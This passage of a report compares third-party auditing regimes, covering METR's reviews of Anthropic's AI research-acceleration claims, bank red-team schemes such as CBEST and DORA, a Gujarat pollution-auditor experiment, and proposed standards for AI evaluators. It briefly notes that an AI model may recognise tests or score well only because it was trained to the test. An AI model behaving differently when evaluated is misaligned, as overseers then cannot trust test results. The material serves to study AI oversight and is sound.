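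Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic and did not change its conclusions.

METR (2026) had been just as critical in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the results were poor evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

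### The November assessment of AI research

METR next studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

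The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of progress, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
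| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

A rate of 2 means that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the effects add up, AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra year's progress and everything else 0.2. METR considered this split substantially uncertain.

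METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than other companies' models. The same data can therefore support quite different estimates, even before anyone removes evidence from the report.

The November estimate could also shorten the time for which the October review remains useful. If limited capabilities are the main reason to think the models are safe, and capabilities are improving twice as fast, that reason could stop holding in about half the time.

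In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public report with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than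 two".

The public and private statements could both be true. But a reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was more confident of staying below the threshold than it was, and an outsider without access could not have corrected that impression.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

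Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety concern if rivals could use the evidence to speed up their research, particularly when Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

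Readers can still check several things:

- METR published its range of estimates and the reasons for its uncertainty.
- It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.
- They can read Anthropic's public *Risk Report* and judge whether its arguments support its conclusions.

They can't check how METR interpreted the missing evidence. That matters because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Another expert could reach a different estimate from the same evidence without either that expert or METR being careless or dishonest.

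Anthropic could have blocked the whole text of the October review, but it cut nothing. It had less power over the November assessment, but METR had much better access and therefore saw far more that Anthropic wanted to keep private. In the model of a clean report, better access can raise detection (d) while making it harder for the public to check what the tester detected.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify.

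The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. There is a precedent for this kind of compromise, since British penetration testers already send confidential reports to the NCSC under CHECK. A parliamentary committee may be less able than a security agency to protect or interpret such material, but it could ask someone qualified to examine it.

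### Does METR's criticism show that it is independent?

METR criticised Anthropic more than once while needing its cooperation, and Anthropic published none of the reports itself. This is good evidence that depending on a company for access does not always stop a tester from criticising it. It is better evidence than a conflict-of-interest policy because it shows what METR did when it had unwelcome findings.

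But both times, METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, which was whether the risk from the current models was low. Its independence would face a harder test if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using, or if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report. Anthropic also has some reason to tolerate moderate criticism, because it benefits from showing that it gives a critic access.

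*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR could not act as an effective check on the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that bank supervisors have legal powers, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR also had only about 35 employees to examine a company with thousands.

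The objections about staffing and power are strong. The November assessment suggests that two and a half people can study one question well in eleven weeks, but they can't monitor a whole company. Publishing a criticism also doesn't force Anthropic to act on it.

Gyges also objects to METR's social and financial ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges traced $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for that programme, and Gyges describes Coefficient Giving's main funders as investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the parties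 always intended the RAND money for METR, but admits having no proof.

METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any remaining ones in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would at least let someone outside this small community decide which ones matter.

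### The dispute over effective altruism

The argument extends well beyond METR. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the expansion of outside testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had raised questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Curi reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics also pointed to the ties with effective altruism that Bak-Coleman had described.

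Evaluators who all worry about the same catastrophe may examine it carefully and overlook other harms, even if none of them wants to please a developer. The evaluators' defenders point to the skill of former developer employees and to METR's refusal of developers' money, but neither resolves this problem of shared beliefs.

Some of the proposed alternatives also have problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would give the job to competitors. Businesses such as Accenture may have fewer ties to effective altruism, but they can gain more from a developer's success.

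Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a different concern in her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the science of measuring whether humans could lose control of AI is still too immature for outsiders simply to "verify" a company's claims. Developers do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. If experts have to rely on judgement, she argues, other people need to see the evidence behind it, or the field can't develop shared standards. Six weeks later, METR published a judgement for which most of the best evidence was missing.

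A public testing body could avoid developers' fees and some of the personal ties, but it would still need access to their models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

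## Bank red-team tests whose scope a regulator approves

Large banks in Britain and the EU also hire testers to attack them. The bank chooses and pays the testing firm, but a financial regulator has to agree to what the firm will attack.

The British scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. In the EU, the TIBER-EU framework describes how to run such tests, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes them compulsory for the most important institutions, including some insurers and stock exchanges. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules under DORA and follows TIBER-EU's method.

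Both schemes use "threat-led" tests, in which the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker and try to carry out a whole attack. The attack might start with an email to an employee and end in the system that makes payments. An ordinary penetration test often examines only one system.

### Agreeing on the scope

A CBEST test usually begins with a letter from the regulator. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator names the business services to test, choosing those whose failure could threaten financial stability, the bank or its customers. The bank proposes the computer systems that support each service and explains why. The two then agree on what the testers will try to do to those systems.

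EU banks first propose the scope of their own tests. A bank must list all its critical or important functions and explain why each one is or isn't in the proposed scope. Its board approves the scope document, and the authority approves it only if the scope is complete and would allow an effective test.

In the earlier example of two servers, a client that feared a heavy penalty left the old one, which was more likely to have a flaw, out of the test. If the servers supported different services, a British regulator could name the service that ran on the old one. If both supported the same service, the bank could still propose only the new server, and the regulator would need to understand the bank's systems well enough to notice the omission.

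CBEST testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has pressed them for a good result, left out vulnerable systems, warned its security staff or altered the report. This gives testers someone to complain to, but a tester who wants more work from the bank still has a reason to keep quiet.

A CBEST test has no pass mark, so banks have less of the motive that reportedly led public bodies to narrow their CHECK tests. They still have some, because supervisors use the results to judge a bank's security. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same bank during the test.

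### The attack on live systems

The bank hires one provider to gather intelligence and another to attack, though under EU rules both teams may come from the same company if they work separately. The intelligence team researches the bank as a criminal would, looking for exposed servers, leaked passwords and useful facts about its staff. It also studies which groups are likely to attack the bank and how they work, then uses its findings to write scenarios for the testers.

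EU tests need at least three scenarios, and only one may rest on a speculative future threat. The authority must approve both the intelligence report and the testers' plan. In Britain, the regulator comments on the intelligence reports at a workshop, and the bank can't treat the reports as final until the provider has addressed those comments.

If the intelligence team finds a serious vulnerability, it must tell the bank immediately, and the bank can repair it. The testers can then simulate the vulnerability during the attack, so they don't lose that route into the bank if it is repaired early.

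The attack takes place on the systems the bank uses every day, unless the law or ethics prevents this. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about it, so that the security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. People who expect a test are more alert than usual.

Under EU rules, the attack must last at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England suggests about 14 weeks for the testing phase and says a whole CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average. By comparison, Rapid7's clients bought about 80 hours of testing.

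Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network. Without it, they might spend the whole test on the outer defences and learn nothing about what an intruder could do inside. The report must record this help so that readers can tell how far the testers got by themselves.

### The report, the repairs and the attestation

CBEST testers normally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. The bank forwards it to the regulator, and all parties discuss it at a workshop. The bank can correct mistakes, but it has to raise them with the regulator. The testers also say what they could have achieved with more time.

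The regulator can demand every draft and the supporting information. A bank that wanted to hide a finding would therefore have to persuade the testers to leave it out of the first draft, or explain why a later draft omitted it. In the model of a clean report, this raises r, the probability of disclosure, for the regulator but not for the public.

The regulator's copy omits staff names and technical evidence such as server names and the commands the testers typed. Leaving these out limits the damage if the copy leaks, but also makes it harder for the regulator to check a finding without going back to the bank.

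The bank then writes a repair plan. In Britain, the regulator reviews the plan and monitors the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer. In the EU, the plan must state the cause of each problem, the people responsible for the repair and the risk of leaving it undone.

At the end of the process, an EU bank receives an attestation that the test followed the rules. It lists the dates, the length of the attack, the functions in scope and any of those functions that the testers did not reach. It does not have to include any findings, so another regulator could learn from it what the test covered but not how well the bank did.

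Britain introduced a lighter scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 for institutions whose failure would be less dangerous to the financial system. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024) lets the firm manage the test. If the firm disagrees with a report, it can add caveats before the regulator sees the report. Testers who suspect manipulation report it to CREST. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Regulator Summary* (2024) lists what the firm must submit.

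| | CBEST | EU tests under DORA | STAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Regulator names the services, bank proposes the systems, both agree on the targets | Bank proposes, authority approves | Firm and its testers; regulator may comment |
| Who does the testing | Accredited outside firm chosen by the bank | Outside firm chosen by the bank, or the bank's own staff if the authority agrees | Accredited outside firm chosen by the firm under test |
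| What the authority receives | Draft and final reports, repair plan | Reports from the testers and the defenders, a summary, repair plan | Executive summaries, repair plan |

STAR-FS is closer to current AI testing because the client can accept or reject the regulator's comments on scope. But the regulator still receives a repair plan.

### Frequency and qualifications

British regulators choose which institutions to test during regular supervision, and they can also ask for a test after an incident. Under DORA, an institution required to do threat-led tests must do one at least every three years, although its authority can change the interval, according to Springlex's copy of the law, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). *DORA*, a page by the Austrian financial regulator FMA, adds that banks must test critical systems by ordinary means at least once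 a year. No regulator has therefore approved the scope of most of the testing done between two threat-led tests.

CBEST testers need accreditation from the Bank of England, membership of CREST and staff who have passed CREST's exams in simulated attacks. The EU rules rely more on experience. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years in the field and two other testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier tests. The authority can stop a bank from hiring a team that doesn't qualify. A bank that can't find a qualified team may hire a less experienced one if it takes steps to reduce the risks.

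An EU bank may use its own staff as testers if the authority agrees. The team needs at least three people, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group for a year, and every third test must use external testers. A team that mixes staff and external testers counts as internal. The threat intelligence provider must always be external.

These rules set a minimum level of competence, but in the earlier comparisons of testers, experience and certificates only weakly predicted who would find the most flaws. The long attack and the leg-ups may help testers find flaws more than their qualifications do.

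### What the tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. They broke in through unpatched systems and weak passwords, and they found passwords that staff had stored in spreadsheets and open file shares. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly tuned alarms let testers go unnoticed, and weak barriers between parts of a network let them move around once inside.

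The count of 469 is hard to interpret because a successful tactic may be only a small step in an attack, and the summary doesn't give the number of tactics that failed. It also omits how many of the 13 institutions had each weakness and at how many the testers could have stopped a critical service.

The tests keep finding the same kinds of weakness. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic security practices, and the next year FIN (2024), a newsletter on financial regulation, reported continued gaps in basic defences. Banks may not be learning from the tests, or the regulators may be testing different institutions each year, so that one bank fixes its weaknesses and the next one tested has the same ones. Retesting the same banks would distinguish between these explanations.

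A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted them to supplement continuous testing inside the bank. This is reasonable because a bank changes its systems many times between tests.

### Do these tests find more than ordinary ones?

The published CBEST summaries don't compare the tests with ordinary penetration tests, so they provide no evidence that regulator-approved tests find more weaknesses. Comparing the number of findings wouldn't isolate the effect of regulator approval, because the tests also differ in length, staffing and method.

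Time alone could make a large difference to whether a test finds a flaw. In the earlier illustration, a tester needs 200 hours on average to find one. An 80-hour test would find it with probability 0.33. Three people working full-time for 12 weeks would find it with probability above 0.99, even if the bank had chosen the scope itself.

Regulators could measure their own contribution fairly easily. They have both the bank's first proposed scope and the version they approved, so they could count the serious findings in systems they had added. Many such findings would clearly show that approval is worth the effort. Almost none would mean either that the banks had proposed honest scopes or that the regulators had failed to spot what was missing.

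Until someone publishes such figures, the case for having a regulator approve the scope depends on an argument about incentives. That argument is strong if a bank knows its vulnerabilities and would rather not test them, but weak if neither the bank nor the regulator knows where they are.

### Costs and weaknesses

The schemes' guides give no prices, but the tests are clearly expensive. A bank must pay two specialist teams for months of work and take senior staff away from other duties, while the authority assigns its own staff to every test. Attacks on live systems can also cause crashes or damage data. The European Commission wants to restrict the tests to institutions for which the complexity and risk are justified.

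Qualified testers also seem to be scarce. The British timetable depends partly on when providers are available, and the EU makes an exception for less experienced teams, which would be unnecessary if every bank could easily find qualified testers.

The public learns little about individual banks from these tests. Until 2023, the regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms, according to the law firm Linklaters' article *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish a summary that names no institution. Naming a bank with unrepaired flaws would help criminals and give banks a new reason to fear findings. But without names, customers have to trust the regulator to make banks fix the flaws.

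The bank still chooses its tester, so the tester has an incentive to please it. The Bank of England strongly encourages banks to change provider between tests and says regulators will ask those that don't to explain why. Rotation helps with the blind spots of any one firm but does less to reduce the incentive, because a firm that can't do the next CBEST test may still hope to sell the bank other services. Gujarat's reform of pollution auditing went further by taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

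### What could carry over to AI

Several of these rules could apply to AI with little change. An AI developer could list every important use of a model and every danger it considered, and explain each one it left out of the test. An authority could see the testers' drafts and track the fixes. This would help with the problem Casper and colleagues found, that outsiders can't tell whether developers acted on most of the serious findings.

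AI testers already get something like a leg-up when a developer gives them a model with fewer safeguards. Secrecy is harder to copy, because a bank can hide a test by telling only a few people, whereas an AI tester has to keep the model itself from recognising the test.

Regulators and banks can also agree fairly easily on which services are critical, such as payments. AI has no agreed list of critical functions, and a model that can answer questions on any subject might cause harm in ways nobody has listed. Bank testers can also base their scenarios on years of real attacks. AI testers have recent incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but some of the dangers that worry them most have never occurred. They would need more than the one speculative scenario that the EU rules allow.

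A regulator's approval of the scope adds little unless the regulator has the expertise to notice what the client left out. In the earlier table, a clean report from a perfect tester with a narrow scope lowers the probability of a flaw only from 0.5 to 0.41. If a regulator noticed and restored half of what the client had left out, a clean report would lower the probability to 0.26. If the regulator noticed and restored only a tenth, the probability would be 0.39.

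The British government's AI institute has some of this expertise, but it depends on developers to cooperate. A bank would find it much harder to refuse a CBEST letter, because the regulator that sends it also supervises the bank.

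## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Banks still choose and pay the firms that run simulated attacks on them, even when a regulator approves the scope. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a system in which the audited factories did neither. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports this two-year study of the private auditors who measured factory pollution. A lottery determined which factories came under the new system, so the results are much stronger evidence about incentives than a comparison of voting-machine laboratories.

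### How factories bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the category the study covered hired and paid a certified private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air emissions and waste water, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

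The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove its certification for filing false reports. Even so, factories, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable.

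Factories that chose and paid their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, then roughly $480. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

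### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The lottery put 233 of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
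3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups.

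### How many reports were false

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

Factories knew when the auditors were coming, so some may have run their pollution controls properly for the day. That could explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks, but it doesn't as easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Some auditors were probably writing down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

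The next table uses the study's estimates for all the pollutants. The last row assumes that every violation the auditors reported was real. If some were not, both figures in that row would be higher.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Probability of a violation after an auditor reports none | 34% | 8% |

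Under the old system, the regulator could learn little from a clean reading. In the model of a clean report, the chance that a real violation reached the regulator rose from about 0.35 under the old system to 0.86 under the new one. Auditors had to measure the same pollutants in both groups, so the improvement came from detection and disclosure, not from a wider scope.

The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from 29 per cent to about 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of factories as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

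Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, a difference that can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new system. Comparing the same firms' readings directly with back-checks gave a result in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

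### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the combined reduction in air and water pollutants at 28 per cent.

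The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the factories had a record of violations.

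The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a factory was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face these penalties if its auditor reported honestly.

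Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions, and their figure for the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### Which part of the package worked?

The lottery made the two groups similar on average, so it is reasonable to conclude that the new system caused the difference in reporting. But every factory under the new system got the random assignment of auditors, the pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from each. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

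Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor whose work nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. Back-checks do little if the factory still decides whom to rehire, because auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling. The reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

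The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. The pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, interrupting a steady decline. The bonus may have caused the rise, but the researchers had also just used the first year's readings to show auditors how they would measure accuracy. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system then reported more accurately at such factories, which suggests that the risk of being caught mattered by itself.

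The result therefore gives little support to a reform that changes only who pays. The experiment does not show that reports would improve if an AI developer paid its fees through a pool but still chose the tester.

### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted a version of the new system across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and that factories pay a fixed price. 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. Neither organisation mentions a central pool or a bonus for accuracy in the statewide scheme. J-PAL's press release, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, describes the changes as "part of those tested".

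It is unclear whether auditors stayed honest. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade if, say, the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined audit reports from 26 industrial sites for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found chimney readings that did not match the regulator's inspections or automatic monitors. The chapter doesn't give the number of mismatches or say whether the auditors' figures were too low, so it doesn't show whether the auditors were still honest.

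CAG also found gaps in what the auditors checked, which random assignment would not fix. They had measured noise only in the daytime, even though a different limit applied at night, and the regulator had not objected. The reports were not public. The regulator was also overstretched. The number of permits it had issued under the main pollution laws more than tripled between 2007–08 and 2019–20, while the number of samples it took each year rose by only a quarter.

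The national government has copied part of the reform. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave later guidelines to set the fee and how it reaches the auditor. The rules create an agency to monitor auditors, but its listed duties do not include repeating a set share of their readings. The rules also provide for audits that a factory's owner assigns. Mongabay India's *External auditors to ‘supplement’ monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest from payment.

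The government gave the National Productivity Council that monitoring role in March 2026, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May, the council was still telling auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### Back-checking a red team

A second team can check a pollution audit by measuring the chimney's dust emissions again a few days later. It can check a red team's findings in a similar way, by replaying the attacks. But if the red team reported no flaws, the second team has no attack to replay. It can only search again, and it may find flaws that an honest first team missed.

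Suppose an AI model has five serious flaws, and any competent team has a 20 per cent chance of finding each one, which is within the range of the professionals on the university network. An honest team will find none of them about 33 per cent of the time. When that happens, a second, equally good team will find at least one about 67 per cent of the time, and an authority that treated this as proof of a false report would wrongly penalise the first team. Paying teams for agreeing with each other would also encourage them to search the same obvious places.

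Some of a red team's work is easier to check. A second team can read the transcripts to see whether the first ran the tests it described, or repeat a fixed set of prompts and count the harmful answers. These checks would catch testers who skipped tests, as some auditors skipped their samples. They would be much less useful for identifying a team that worked hard but had no good ideas.

An authority could also plant flaws, as in the code review with seven known vulnerabilities, and see which ones appear in the report. Any flaw left out would count against the tester, whether overlooked or hidden. But normally only the developer can alter the model, and a developer that knew where the flaws were could warn the tester. The authority would need its own access to the model, or a separate model that testers could not distinguish from an ordinary assignment. The authority would also learn little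 about how well testers find dangers that nobody thought to plant.

### Assigning testers when few are skilled

Random assignment did little to reduce the skill of auditing in Gujarat, because certified auditors all had to take the same standard samples. AI testers differ much more in skill. Suppose five firms would detect a given flaw with probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose also that assigned firms disclose everything they find, while a developer that chooses its own tester suppresses half of the findings.

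| Who chooses the tester | Detection (d) | Disclosure (r) | Chance that readers learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which picks the best firm | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Developer, which picks the weakest firm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Lottery | 0.3 on average | 1 | 0.30 |

The lottery is much better than letting a developer choose a weak tester, but slightly worse than letting it hire the best one, even though the developer in that case hides half of the findings. An authority could limit the lottery to firms that had shown skill in the relevant subject, but in a specialised field such as biological weapons, that might leave only one or two firms.

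Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would also suit an embedded evaluator who has to understand a developer's training and monitoring systems. But they would give the two sides more time to become friendly, so the authority would still need to check the work.

### Funding the pool and making clients take part

In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the pool and ran the lottery themselves. For AI, someone would have to collect the money, decide which firms were eligible and set the fees. According to Anthropic, no such pool exists yet.

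Setting the fee for AI red teaming would be harder than in Gujarat, where the researchers could work out the cost from the regulator's sampling charges. A search for unknown flaws has no set endpoint, so the same fee might buy a week's work or a month's. A tester who receives a flat fee and doesn't need the client's approval to get more work can earn more by stopping early. Back-checks reduced this temptation in Gujarat, so an AI pool would depend heavily on them, although they are the hardest part of the reform to copy.

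Clients also have to take part. A Gujarat factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but roughly 30 per cent of the factories in the study did not submit one in a given year, some because they had closed or said they were exempt. American AI developers can decline an outside test without a comparable penalty. They can also leave a problem unfixed after it is published, whereas the most polluting factories in Gujarat had good reason to fear that the regulator would cut off their electricity.

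## Proposed rules for AI testers: independence, access and publication

American AI developers that agree to an outside test can largely set its terms. Five documents published between December 2025 and September 2026 propose standard terms instead. OpenAI wrote one, and testers and researchers wrote the rest. None is law, so developers can ignore them.

### Who proposed what

The AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for testers to fill in. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the tester. The tester must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

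Some testers who use the standard also helped create it. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. These testers know which contract terms cause trouble, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet.

The Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 calls for more than AEF-1 does, and its proposals apply to evaluators who work inside a developer. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

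*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, is the most ambitious of the five. It proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety claims and judge the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, although being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

OpenAI published its principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, explains their two key terms. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should name the risks, conditions and assumptions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

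Apollo Research's principles followed on 30 September. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and then report publicly, and it calls the principles a minimal starting point.

The table compares the main terms. It also draws on what OpenAI and Apollo have published elsewhere about payment, access and disclosure.

| | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Brundage and colleagues | OpenAI | Apollo |
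|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Never depends on the findings | Disclose financial ties; look for alternatives to fees from the client | Offers compensation that does not depend on the result | Market-rate fees that do not depend on the result |
| Scope | Models, serious incidents and company practices | Four kinds of risk, across the whole company | Four areas, including safety cases and safeguards | Safety claims about models that subvert their developer |
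| Access | Same as highly privileged employees | In proportion to the scope and the level of assurance | "Grey box" access for testing safeguards | Same as employees |
| Publication | Tester has editorial control; redactions only on listed grounds | Full report for the board and sometimes regulators; shorter or redacted version for others | Developer gets time to fix findings and may request redactions | Public reports |
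| Conditions to disclose | Methods, access and terms | Scope and level of assurance | System, tools, methods, resources and checks | Conditions and limits of the work |

### Who should pay the testers

The Forum, OpenAI and Apollo Research all reject fees that depend on the result. Testers disagree about whether to take developers' money at all. METR refuses it. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the company generally asks for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to work like an established industry. Apollo turns down other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates.

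Transluce would accept payment for an evaluation if both it and the developer disclosed this, but by November 2026 it had never done a paid evaluation. Without fees, it has to find money elsewhere. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees gave 32 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees gave 6 per cent, all as unrestricted personal donations.

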